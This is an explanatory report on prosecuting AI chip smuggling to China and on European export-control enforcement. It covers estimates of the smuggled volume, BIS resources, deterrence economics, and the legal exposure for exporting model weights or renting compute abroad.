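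German courts have imposed some longer terms for sanctions offences. In July 2024 a Stuttgart court sentenced a German-Russian businessman to six years and nine months for exporting electronic components to Russia in breach of EU sanctions. His customers included a supplier to the maker of Orlan-10 military drones. He was charged under Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act, which also covers ordinary export-control offences.

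German prosecutors could not charge companies when Bauer and Bromley wrote, but courts could confiscate the proceeds of crime. In 2019, three executives of the gunmaker Sig Sauer received suspended sentences after admitting their part in sending pistols to Colombia with papers that named the United States as the destination. The company had to pay more than €18.5 million.

In July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced a Russian engineer to three years in prison for passing chipmaking information to a contact in Russia. He had worked for ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and the chip company NXP. He was convicted of violating sanctions, so the case does not show what a Dutch court would do if the same information went to an unsanctioned Chinese company. The case is still a significant precedent, because in 2019 Bauer and Bromley had found no EU prosecution for transferring controlled technology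 by electronic or other intangible means.

### Why European cases fail

Bauer and Bromley drew on a workshop with licensing officers, customs officials and prosecutors from across Europe, and on seven detailed cases. Their study is better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how often they cause cases to fail, because it does not count failures by reason and most of its examples ended in convictions.

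Many cases never start because customs authorities mainly collect revenue and check imports, and few officers can recognise a controlled component. Because officers find few illegal exports, managers give the work low priority and staff gain little experience, which leads to even fewer cases. Even Germany, the EU's largest exporter, generally handled fewer than a hundred criminal proceedings a year.

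In countries where an attempted export is not a crime, officers who stop a suspicious shipment may make it impossible to prosecute. They can instead let the goods leave under surveillance, but might lose track of them.

Prosecutors also commonly have trouble proving what the exporter knew, though the difficulty varies by country. Swedish prosecutors have to show that the defendant knew about the controls, at least for the more serious offences. Dutch prosecutors only have to show that the defendant meant to carry out the export, not that the defendant knew it was illegal. British and German law includes some strict liability rules.

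An exporter's knowledge matters most for goods that are not on a control list. Under the EU's "catch-all" rule, an exporter needs a licence for unlisted goods if the government has warned of a dangerous use or the exporter already knows of one. *EU Technology Trade Sanctions on Russia*, a report by the campaign coalition B4Ukraine, argues that this threshold is too high. An exporter who avoids asking questions may never learn enough to need a licence. The directive's negligence rule does not solve this problem, because it applies only to listed goods.

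An official warning letter can supply the missing proof, as it did against Euroturbine. But some prosecutors could not show that a letter had arrived, that its wording was precise enough or that the right person at the company had read it. Such a letter binds the exporter only in the country that issued it, so a company with an office elsewhere in the EU may be able to ship from there.

Since May 2026, British officials have been able to tell an exporter that goods for a country such as Kazakhstan might go on to Russia, and the exporter then needs a licence. Before that, prosecutors had to prove that the exporter knew where the goods would end up.

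Some evidence never reaches the court because intelligence agencies may refuse to reveal a source, or may have promised another government not to share its information. Withholding the evidence from the defendant can make the trial unfair. Prosecutors can use intercepted calls as evidence in Germany, but generally not in Britain.

Technical disputes and foreign evidence add years to prosecutions. Judges and prosecutors who rarely see these cases may face specialist defence lawyers, and a country that wanted the goods is unlikely to help prove what it did with them. Spanish police arrested four people in April 2014 over machine tools that they suspected were going to Iran. More than five years later, the case had not come to trial.

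## How much smuggling is never prosecuted, and does prosecution deter it?

Most AI chip smuggling to China has probably never led to a charge. The American cases cover roughly 6 to 23 per cent of the computing power that the research group Epoch AI estimates smugglers had moved to China by the end of 2025. That estimate is so uncertain that the true share could be as low as 3 per cent or as high as 50. Prices of smuggled servers rose steeply after prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder in March 2026, which is the best sign so far that a prosecution affected the trade. But Chinese demand was growing at the same time, and no published study appears to have separated the effects of the two.

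### Estimates of the trade

In 2023 the trade looked small. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds, or possibly a few thousand, controlled chips would enter China that year (CNAS, 2023).

CNAS's next study, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The study extrapolated from deals that journalists had reported. Its model simulated shell companies that buy small batches from resellers in third countries, and front companies that pose as cloud providers, buy in bulk and send part of the stock on to China. The study also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock sellers claimed to have implied about 100,000 H100s, though some of those claims may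 well have been false.

The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It counts in H100-equivalents, so a B200 counts as about two and a half chips and an older A100 as about a third of one. Epoch estimated the trade in two ways:

- **From the supply side.** Epoch added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press reports, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody had noticed. This gave about 530,000.
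- **From the Chinese market.** Epoch multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the amount each one probably sold, then added chips that buyers obtained without a dealer. This gave about 700,000.

Combining the two estimates gave 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Some of the same deals appear in both, so their rough agreement is less reassuring than if they were independent.

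Epoch compares its result with an estimate by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk. Zakaria projected the CNAS figure for 2024 into 2025, so the three estimates are not independent.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, first study | 2023 | Hundreds of chips | Up to the low thousands |
| CNAS, second study | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
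| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch's central figure would be about a third of China's computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. Epoch's figure is closer to a quarter of that total.

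Customs records provide possible evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on journalists finding smugglers. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap of more than $3 billion, but so could ordinary differences in how two countries record goods that pass through a third. Some of the servers may also have held no controlled chips.

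Researchers who count only documented shipments find far less smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a report by a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. It also found 56 restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months. These counts are solid evidence that the trade exists, but they are weak evidence of its size.

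The estimates could also be too low. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* cites a report by The Information that at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached Chinese companies since 2023 through firms linked to Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. At the prices Epoch uses for Megaspeed, that would be nearly 500,000 H100-equivalents from one network. But the $7.5 billion figure came from people close to Huang and may include chips that stayed outside China.

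### How much the US charges cover

The next table converts the US cases into H100-equivalents, counting only chips that allegedly reached China. Hsu admitted his part, but most of the other amounts are unproven. Yuan and Gong share a row with Hsu because they are part of the same investigation, and separate rows might count the same chips twice.

| Case | Value in the charges or plea | Low count | High count |
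|---|---|---|---|
| New York servers | $510 million sent to China in spring 2025; $2.5 billion in orders | 29,000 | 141,000 |
| Lui | More than $300 million | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| Hsu, Hao Global, Yuan and Gong | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| ALX | Tens of millions of dollars | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Tampa | 400 A100s exported | 130 | 130 |
| Atlanta | $170 million main order, never shipped | 0 | 0 |
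| Total | | About 41,000 | About 153,000 |

Epoch made most of the conversions. The low New York figure is Epoch's chip count scaled down by the ratio of $510 million to $2.5 billion. The figure for Lui is based on the assumption that he sold only eight-chip H100 servers, all at the price in the one order that prosecutors described. That estimate is probably too high, because he also sold A100s.

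These totals are 6 and 23 per cent of Epoch's central estimate. Across Epoch's full range, the shares run from 3 to 53 per cent. Singapore's fraud case would add about two percentage points to the central shares if the servers went on to China. The Taiwanese case falls outside the period because its servers left in 2026.

Convictions cover much less. The chips in the Hsu and ALX cases make up about 0.5 per cent of Epoch's central estimate. Sun has admitted taking part in the New York conspiracy, and including those shipments raises the share to at least 5 per cent.

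These percentages are also partly circular. Epoch's total depends on its assumption about what share of diversion had come to light, so dividing the charges by that total partly reproduces the assumption. Epoch chose a central value of about 25 per cent, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The upper limit is 80 per cent in its text but 60 per cent in a note. Press reports can't establish the true share, because reporters and investigators may both miss the most careful smugglers.

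### Staff and budgets

Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that his enforcement unit had 299 positions, $122 million for the fiscal year, and more cases and leads than it could handle. Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* gave an earlier count of 247 staff, so the unit had grown by about a fifth. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), citing The Atlantic, reports that the unit has fewer than 200 special agents, who investigate crimes.

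The number of staff abroad matters most for chips, but the figures conflict. Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported 12 export control officers overseas in mid-2025. A year later Kessler put the number at 25 enforcement officials, but The Atlantic counted about a dozen agents in November 2026. Some of the 25 may not be agents, or some posts may be empty.

The agency as a whole received $235 million in fiscal 2026, up from $191 million the year before but short of the $303 million it had requested. It asked for $450 million for 2027, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. The request would more than double the enforcement unit to 669 positions and put 65 officials abroad. A bill described in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million.

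More funding may not solve all of BIS's problems. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed. Part of the increase went to a new office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains.

Former officials told CBS News that BIS had also lost up to 50 skilled staff in 18 months, including experts on chips and diversion. The Atlantic reported that three or four agents at a time had guarded Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, instead of investigating. The Commerce Department said he had faced serious threats.

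A more serious allegation is that officials blocked cases their agents had already found. Four unnamed sources in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* said dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips nearly stopped in 2025, and one put the number at 50 or 60. They also said investigators began passing cases to the FBI. Lutnick's spokesman called the interference allegation "completely false". According to RedState, the Commerce Department's inspector general had already opened a review on 20 November 2026 of how BIS oversees advanced chips. If the sources are right, some smuggling went unprosecuted for reasons that more agents would not have changed.

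### Why installed servers are hard to check

Officers posted abroad carried out about 88 per cent of BIS's 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, in 73 countries. The 12 officers averaged about 135 checks each, or more than two a week. Finding a server in the right building shows only where it was that day, and the owner could move it the following week.

Inspections can also fail to detect diversion. The replicas in the New York case were meant to pass this kind of inspection, and the people preparing them allegedly used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. Manufacturers do their own checks, but GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* notes that these often fall to local salespeople, who have an incentive to complete the sale.

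Nvidia found about 86,000 of the 136,000 or more processors that Megaspeed had imported, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch cites. The missing 50,000 could have gone to China or could have been in storage or in transit. Epoch's model therefore includes the full range of possibilities, from none of them having gone to China to all of them.

Investigators depend heavily on sellers for records of who bought which machines, but the sellers may not know where the machines ended up. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December 2026 that the diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also said that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments were blocked.

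Sales to Megaspeed continued while the US was investigating the company. Huang testified that he learned of the investigation in 2024, but Nvidia did not put Megaspeed on its no-sale list until June 2025. The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?* reports that Megaspeed increased its purchases in the spring of 2025, ahead of the expected licence rule. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no government had charged it by December 2026.

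Tips can reveal smuggling that inspections miss, which is one argument for the proposals to reward whistleblowers. Arresting a repeat smuggler can also expose years of earlier shipments through phone and bank records, so officials may eventually learn of chips they had no chance of stopping.

### What research on deterrence has found

Economists often start from Gary Becker's 1968 model, in which a would-be offender weighs the gain from a crime against the likely punishment. In its simplest form, doubling the sentence deters as much as doubling the chance of receiving it. Studies of real offenders mostly suggest that the chance of being caught deters more than the length of the sentence, which is also the conclusion of Daniel Nagin's review of the research, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013).

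Some of the best evidence on deterrence comes from Buenos Aires, where the government posted police outside Jewish and Muslim buildings after a bomb destroyed a Jewish centre in 1994. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky (2004) found that car thefts fell by about 75 per cent on the guarded blocks, with little change a block or two away. The government had chosen the blocks for reasons unrelated to car theft, so the police probably caused the drop.

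Long sentences can deter too. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years to life for another felony. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2007) estimated that the law cut felony arrests in this group by 17 to 20 per cent, a modest effect for such an extreme penalty. Many offenders give little weight to what might happen years from now, and many don't know the maximum sentence.

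These studies are an imperfect guide to chip smuggling. Someone who sets up a front company and forges end-user papers has time to think about the law, and may pay more attention to sentences than a car thief does. But they can also spend money on avoiding detection, and the organisers can often stay in China, where they face almost no risk of arrest whatever the maximum sentence is.

Smuggling networks may also replace the people they lose. Harold Pollack and Peter Reuter (2014) reviewed research on illegal drugs and found little evidence that tougher enforcement raised prices, which should rise if enforcement makes drugs scarcer. Chips may be different because only a few companies make advanced AI servers, whereas many farmers can grow coca. A smuggler who loses a trusted supplier may therefore struggle to find another.

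The Commerce Department (2026) has argued that fines under ECRA are too low to deter, and compared them with the roughly $1.2 million per violation available for arms exports. The comparison matters mainly for small sales, because ECRA allows fines of up to twice the transaction value, which would be $20 million for a $10 million shipment of servers.

### A smuggler's expected gain

Suppose a smuggler buys ten B300 servers for $550,000 each, or $5.5 million in all, and sells them in China. If convicted, the smuggler forfeits the whole sale price and spends a year in prison, close to the only confirmed sentence in an AI chip case. Assume that the smuggler would pay $1 million to avoid that year, and ignore shipping costs, bribes and legal fees. The expected gain is then:

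Profit − chance of conviction × (sale price + $1 million)

The three profit margins below are based on market reports. The lowest, $100,000 per server, is close to what sellers of the earlier B200 servers made in mid-2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. The other two correspond to B300 prices of $1 million and $3 million, which traders reported in April and November 2026. Gains are for the whole deal, in millions of dollars.

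| Profit per server | 5% chance of conviction | 10% | 20% | 40% | Chance at which the deal stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.63 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 | 13% |
| $450,000 | 3.95 | 3.40 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 41% |
| $2.45 million | 22.95 | 21.40 | 18.30 | 12.10 | 79% |

Suppose the chance of conviction starts at 10 per cent. Doubling it reduces the expected gain by $750,000 at the lowest margin, which turns a profitable deal into a losing one. Doubling ECRA's maximum sentence from 20 to 40 years has no effect if judges keep imposing one-year sentences. If they imposed two years instead, the expected gain would fall by only $100,000. Judges would have to add seven and a half years to match doubling the chance of conviction.

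This advantage depends on the forfeiture. If the money is already in China and out of reach, the smuggler's only penalty on conviction is the year in prison. Doubling the chance of conviction or doubling the time served would then each reduce the expected gain by $100,000, and the smuggler would still expect to gain from the deal at every chance of conviction in the table.

The result also depends on how much the smuggler fears prison. Suppose a smuggler would pay $5 million to avoid each year in prison, and forfeiture is included again. At the lowest margin, adding about 2.3 years to the sentence would then deter that person as much as doubling the chance of conviction. Longer sentences could deter some people if judges impose them. At the highest margin, the deal is worthwhile unless the chance of conviction is nearly 80% or more.

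A smuggler who faces a 10 per cent chance of conviction on each deal has a 65 per cent chance of at least one conviction over ten deals. Prosecution should therefore deter repeated smuggling more than a single large shipment.

### Prices and routes since the charges

A B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025. By April 2026 the price was about 7 million yuan, or $1 million, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. Four industry sources said prices had climbed since the start of the year but rose sharply once the grey market came under pressure, and they linked the shortage to the March charges against Liaw. The American price rose by only about 10 per cent over the same period, so a worldwide rise in server prices can't explain much of the change.

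Rising demand in China could explain some of it. Several Chinese AI companies reported that use of their models had grown six- or sevenfold since December, and the legal H200 sales that might have eased the shortage had not begun. The case could also have reduced supply by closing a channel that had allegedly handled billions of dollars' worth of servers, even if it deterred no one.

Prices kept rising, and had passed 8 million yuan by the middle of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. In November, sellers in Shenzhen were asking $3 million to $3.4 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. By then the increase had other causes. The rule of 19 November restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad, and Nvidia had reportedly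 asked its partners to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* warned that some of the advertisers could be middlemen or scammers, so the asking prices may not be what buyers paid.

High prices also weaken deterrence. In the example above, a 20 per cent chance of conviction makes the deal unprofitable at the mid-2025 margin, but at the April 2026 price the same smuggler expects to make $2.3 million. A crackdown that drives up prices without making convictions more likely gives the remaining smugglers more incentive to continue.

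There is little evidence that charges have changed smuggling routes. The first American arrests and the announcement of Operation Gatekeeper came in 2025, but the Taiwanese defendants allegedly sent servers to China by several routes in early 2026. Chinese research institutes and universities were still buying restricted chips in November, eight months after the charges against Liaw, though the chips could have entered China earlier.

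## Could sending model weights or computing power abroad be prosecuted?

In December 2026, no US export control applied specifically to model weights. Sending closed weights abroad can still be a crime if the recipient is restricted, and stealing them is a crime wherever they go. Since 19 November 2026, data centres outside the United States have needed a licence to start supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and those already doing so have 90 days to get one.

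### The 2025 control on closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. It covered the weights of the most powerful closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) gives the threshold as 10²⁶ computing operations during training. Sending such weights to any country required a licence unless an exception applied. BIS would normally refuse a licence, except for 18 favoured destinations such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan.

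A common way to estimate training operations is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then by six. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would take about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. At typical efficiency, that would take about 29,000 H100 chips 100 days.

The entry excluded published weights, which anyone can download. It also excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one, so the threshold would rise as developers published larger models, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains. The second exclusion made sense as policy, since there is little point in restricting a model when a more powerful one is free online, but it would have complicated a trial. Prosecutors might have had to prove how much computing went into both the defendant's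 model and the most advanced published one, whose developer could be a foreign company with no duty to help.

A companion rule covered weights that a foreign company trained on controlled American chips. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised cloud companies to ask whether a customer intended to export the finished model, because a provider could be guilty of aiding an unlicensed export.

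None of this led to a prosecution. Two days before the 15 May 2025 compliance deadline, BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Entry 4E091 stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule removed it and the companion rule on foreign-trained weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

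In theory, someone who exported closed weights without a licence in June 2026 could still face charges, because prosecutors can pursue breaches of a rule that officials later revoked. A conviction seems very unlikely. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a company could defend itself by showing that an agency's regulations had misled it about what was legal. An exporter who relied on BIS's announcement could make a similar argument and also deny acting wilfully.

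### Other controls that can reach weights

BIS had classified model weights as technology. The control list no longer names them, but unpublished weights in the United States are still subject to the export regulations. A sender therefore needs a licence for some recipients, including most organisations on the Entity List and almost anyone in Cuba or North Korea. The sender also needs a licence if they know the weights will help make weapons of mass destruction or support military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

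BIS applied similar reasoning to training in a May 2025 policy statement. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS treats training a model for a Chinese-headquartered company as a warning sign of these uses. A foreign company that trained a model capable of supporting them could be added to the Entity List.

Prosecutors could also argue that a model contains technology already on a control list. Suppose a defence contractor trained a model on restricted missile designs, and the model could reproduce them. Sending its weights abroad might then count as exporting the designs. Nobody can read a design from the weights, so an expert would probably have to prompt the model in front of the jury. The defendant could reply that the model had derived its answer from public sources.

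### Four ways a model can reach foreign users

| What happens | Possible offence | Hardest element to prove |
|---|---|---|
| An employee copies closed weights to a foreign server | Export-control offence if the recipient or use is restricted; trade secret theft if the employer did not agree | That the transfer needed a licence |
| A thief steals the weights | Trade secret theft and computer hacking; economic espionage if a foreign government was meant to benefit | Who did it, if the thief is abroad; for espionage, the intended benefit to a government |
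| The developer publishes the weights | Probably none | That export controls apply to published weights |
| A foreign customer uses the model through an interface | Usually none; a sanctions offence if the customer is in Iran, for example | That the developer exported anything, or knew who the customer was |

An engineer at an American AI company who copies its weights to a server in Germany with the company's approval has probably committed no crime, because sending weights to an ordinary German recipient needs no licence. If the server belongs to a Chinese company on the Entity List, a licence is required, and to convict the engineer, prosecutors must prove that the engineer knew the transfer was illegal.

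Under the export regulations, sending an end-to-end encrypted file is not an export if the sender meets certain conditions, including not deliberately storing it in China, Russia or another arms-embargoed country. Prosecutors would then have to show that someone abroad received the key.

If the company didn't approve, prosecutors would probably charge the engineer with stealing a trade secret. Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, uploaded the bank's trading code to a server in Germany in 2009. A jury convicted him under the trade secret law and a law on stolen property. In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), the Second Circuit overturned both convictions. It held that code sent over the internet was not stolen "goods", and that the trade secret law did not cover software Goldman had never meant to sell. Congress amended the trade secret law later that year to cover products and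 services a company uses in commerce, which should include a closed model. The ruling on goods still makes a smuggling charge doubtful for weights, because the smuggling statute covers only "merchandise, article, or object".

A hacker abroad who steals weights can be charged under the same trade secret law if part of the crime took place in the United States. The prosecution must also prove that the developer took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret. The defence could dispute this if the developer let hundreds of employees download them.

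US export controls do not cover published model weights. Information is "published" if the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further, and posting it on the internet is enough. Many "open" models come with licence terms, which a prosecutor could argue are restrictions. That argument looks weak if anyone can download the weights and share them under the same terms.

An employee who leaks weights to the public may be harder to convict than one who sells them. Prosecutors must prove that the leaker intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and the leaker could claim to have acted on principle. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers, and no one appears to have been charged.

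A customer who uses a model through a website or programming interface receives its answers but not its weights. BIS has long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they can't download it and receive no code, software key or controlled technology, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This remains true even if the customer trains a similar model on millions of the answers, though doing so may break the developer's terms. Sanctions on Iran are stricter because they cover services, as the *Mousavi* ruling on the Iranian business contract shows.

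### Why trade secret law is the likelier charge for theft

The best recent guide to this question is the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. He took files on the chips, networks and software that Google used to train large models, and uploaded them to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He did not take model weights. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000.

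While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese company, then founded his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors also alleged that an intern used Ding's identification card to make it appear that Ding was at the office while he was in China.

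In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Unlike trade secret theft, economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Each theft count carries up to 10 years in prison, and each espionage count up to 15. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding did not apply to a government-backed talent programme until later in 2023.

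On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervision. He also had to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. He was appealing as of October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. That month the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

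To win the trade secret counts, prosecutors had to show that the information was secret and valuable, and that Ding took it knowing this would harm Google. They didn't have to prove that any file was on a control list, that it had left the country or that Ding needed a licence. The trade secret elements would usually be easier to prove for closed weights, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. An export charge would be difficult even to bring, because most recipients don't need a licence.

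Ding's sentence is two days shorter than the only confirmed prison term for AI chip smuggling, but he may serve longer because his sentence is too short to earn time off for good conduct. The judge exceeded the standard range of zero to six months. In theft cases, that range depends heavily on the victim's loss, so such a low range suggests the court could not put a large figure on Google's loss. Someone who stole model weights could face a much higher range, because courts can estimate the loss from the cost of developing the secret.

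Prosecutors can't use trade secret law if the owner agreed to the transfer. A company that knowingly sells its own closed weights to a Chinese customer hasn't stolen anything, and the sale breaks no US export rule unless the customer or its planned use is restricted.

### The free speech argument from encryption

If the government removed the exemption for published weights, developers could argue that a licence requirement violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. The main precedents come from the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption software as a military item.

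In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free email encryption program. Copies spread abroad through the internet, and federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating whether this was an unlicensed arms export. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, so no court decided whether putting a program online was a crime.

Three other people sued the government, including Phil Karn, an engineer who got permission to export a book containing encryption code but not a floppy disk with the same code. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal judge in Washington assumed that the code was speech but upheld the export restriction because it was aimed at what the disk could do rather than the ideas on it. The appeals court sent the case back when control of encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department, and the case ended without a final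 ruling on free speech.

Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student at Berkeley. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one in his favour, reasoning that cryptographers use source code, the form that programmers write and read, to exchange ideas. It held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint (a requirement to get permission before speaking) because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no prompt route to a judge. The court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, but the government then relaxed its rules and the rehearing never happened. The case is still often cited as establishing that code is speech.

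*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is the ruling that still stands. Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government can regulate what code does for a strong enough reason. The court sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the encryption rules met that test.

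### Files for 3D-printed guns

Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation, posted files for printing a plastic pistol in 2013. The State Department told it to take them down because posting them might be an unlicensed arms export. The group sued, and in *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (2016) the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the rule while the case continued. The judges worried that files posted during that time would stay online forever. They did not decide whether the files were protected speech.

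The department agreed in 2018 to let the group publish, but several states sued to stop it. In 2020 the government moved most of these files to BIS's control. Under the current regulations, a file ready to be fed into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun's frame or receiver remains controlled even after someone has posted it online. BIS made this change by regulation and relied on the existing ECRA offence for the penalty, and it could remove the exemption for published weights in the same way.

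### Would the argument protect weights?

Developers have some support for calling weights speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about doctors' prescription records, the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. Researchers also publish weights so that others can study a model and check their results.

But *Bernstein* and *Junger* both relied on the fact that people read source code to learn a programmer's ideas, and people don't read model weights for that purpose. Weights are closer to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which the *Bernstein* panel declined to rule on. A court would probably treat a control on weights as aimed at what the model can do, and uphold it if it served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

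The objection to prior restraint looks stronger. Congress has exempted BIS's decisions under ECRA from the usual court review, and the lack of prompt review was one of the *Bernstein* panel's main complaints. A rule that made developers wait indefinitely for permission to publish could fail on that ground even if weights get only limited First Amendment protection.

A free speech defence would not help someone who secretly sends weights to one buyer. John Roth, a Tennessee professor, shared military drone data with foreign students and had controlled data emailed to him in China. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he received four years in prison. The Sixth Circuit upheld his convictions in 2011, although it had ruled in *Junger* in 2000 that source code is speech. Junger wanted to publish his own programs for anyone to read, whereas Roth privately passed on restricted data from an Air Force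 contract. The Ninth Circuit directly rejected a free speech defence in *Mak*, which concerned technical documents for China.

Roth's case would be a good precedent for charging someone who privately exported weights, except that his data was on the Munitions List. Until the government lists weights again, prosecutors would have to show that the export needed a licence for some other reason.

### Renting chips without moving them

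Suppose a data centre in Malaysia legally owns several hundred B300 chips, and engineers in Shanghai log in over the internet to train a model on them. The chips never leave Malaysia. Until November 2026 this appeared to be legal, even though the engineers' employer could not have bought the chips.

That was because BIS had concluded in a 2009 opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, that selling computing capacity was outside its rules. It reasoned that the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

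The new rule restricts the chips and does not define computing power as an export. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026), anyone who sends or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. By National Law Review's calculation, this is 758 H100s or 223 B300s. Each machine in the server example held eight B300s, so 28 of those servers would be enough.

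Operators cannot stay under the limit by splitting the work between connected sites, because BIS adds the sites' capacity together. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats this change of use as an in-country transfer, which needs a licence even though the servers don't move. Data centres that were already selling this much computing power to Chinese companies have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

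The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. Engineers in Shanghai could rent the same chips in Virginia without breaking it, because those chips have never been exported. The rule therefore does not generally ban Chinese companies from using American chips. BIS may prefer that they rent chips in the United States, where American authorities can more easily monitor data centres.

### Who could be charged over rented chips

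Prosecutors could charge a chip seller with violating ECRA for shipping servers to a data centre that it knew would rent them to Chinese companies above the limit. They could charge the data centre's operator for starting such rentals without a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale notes that there is no exception for American-owned operators. A Chinese company that hid its ownership to rent the chips could be guilty of causing the violation.

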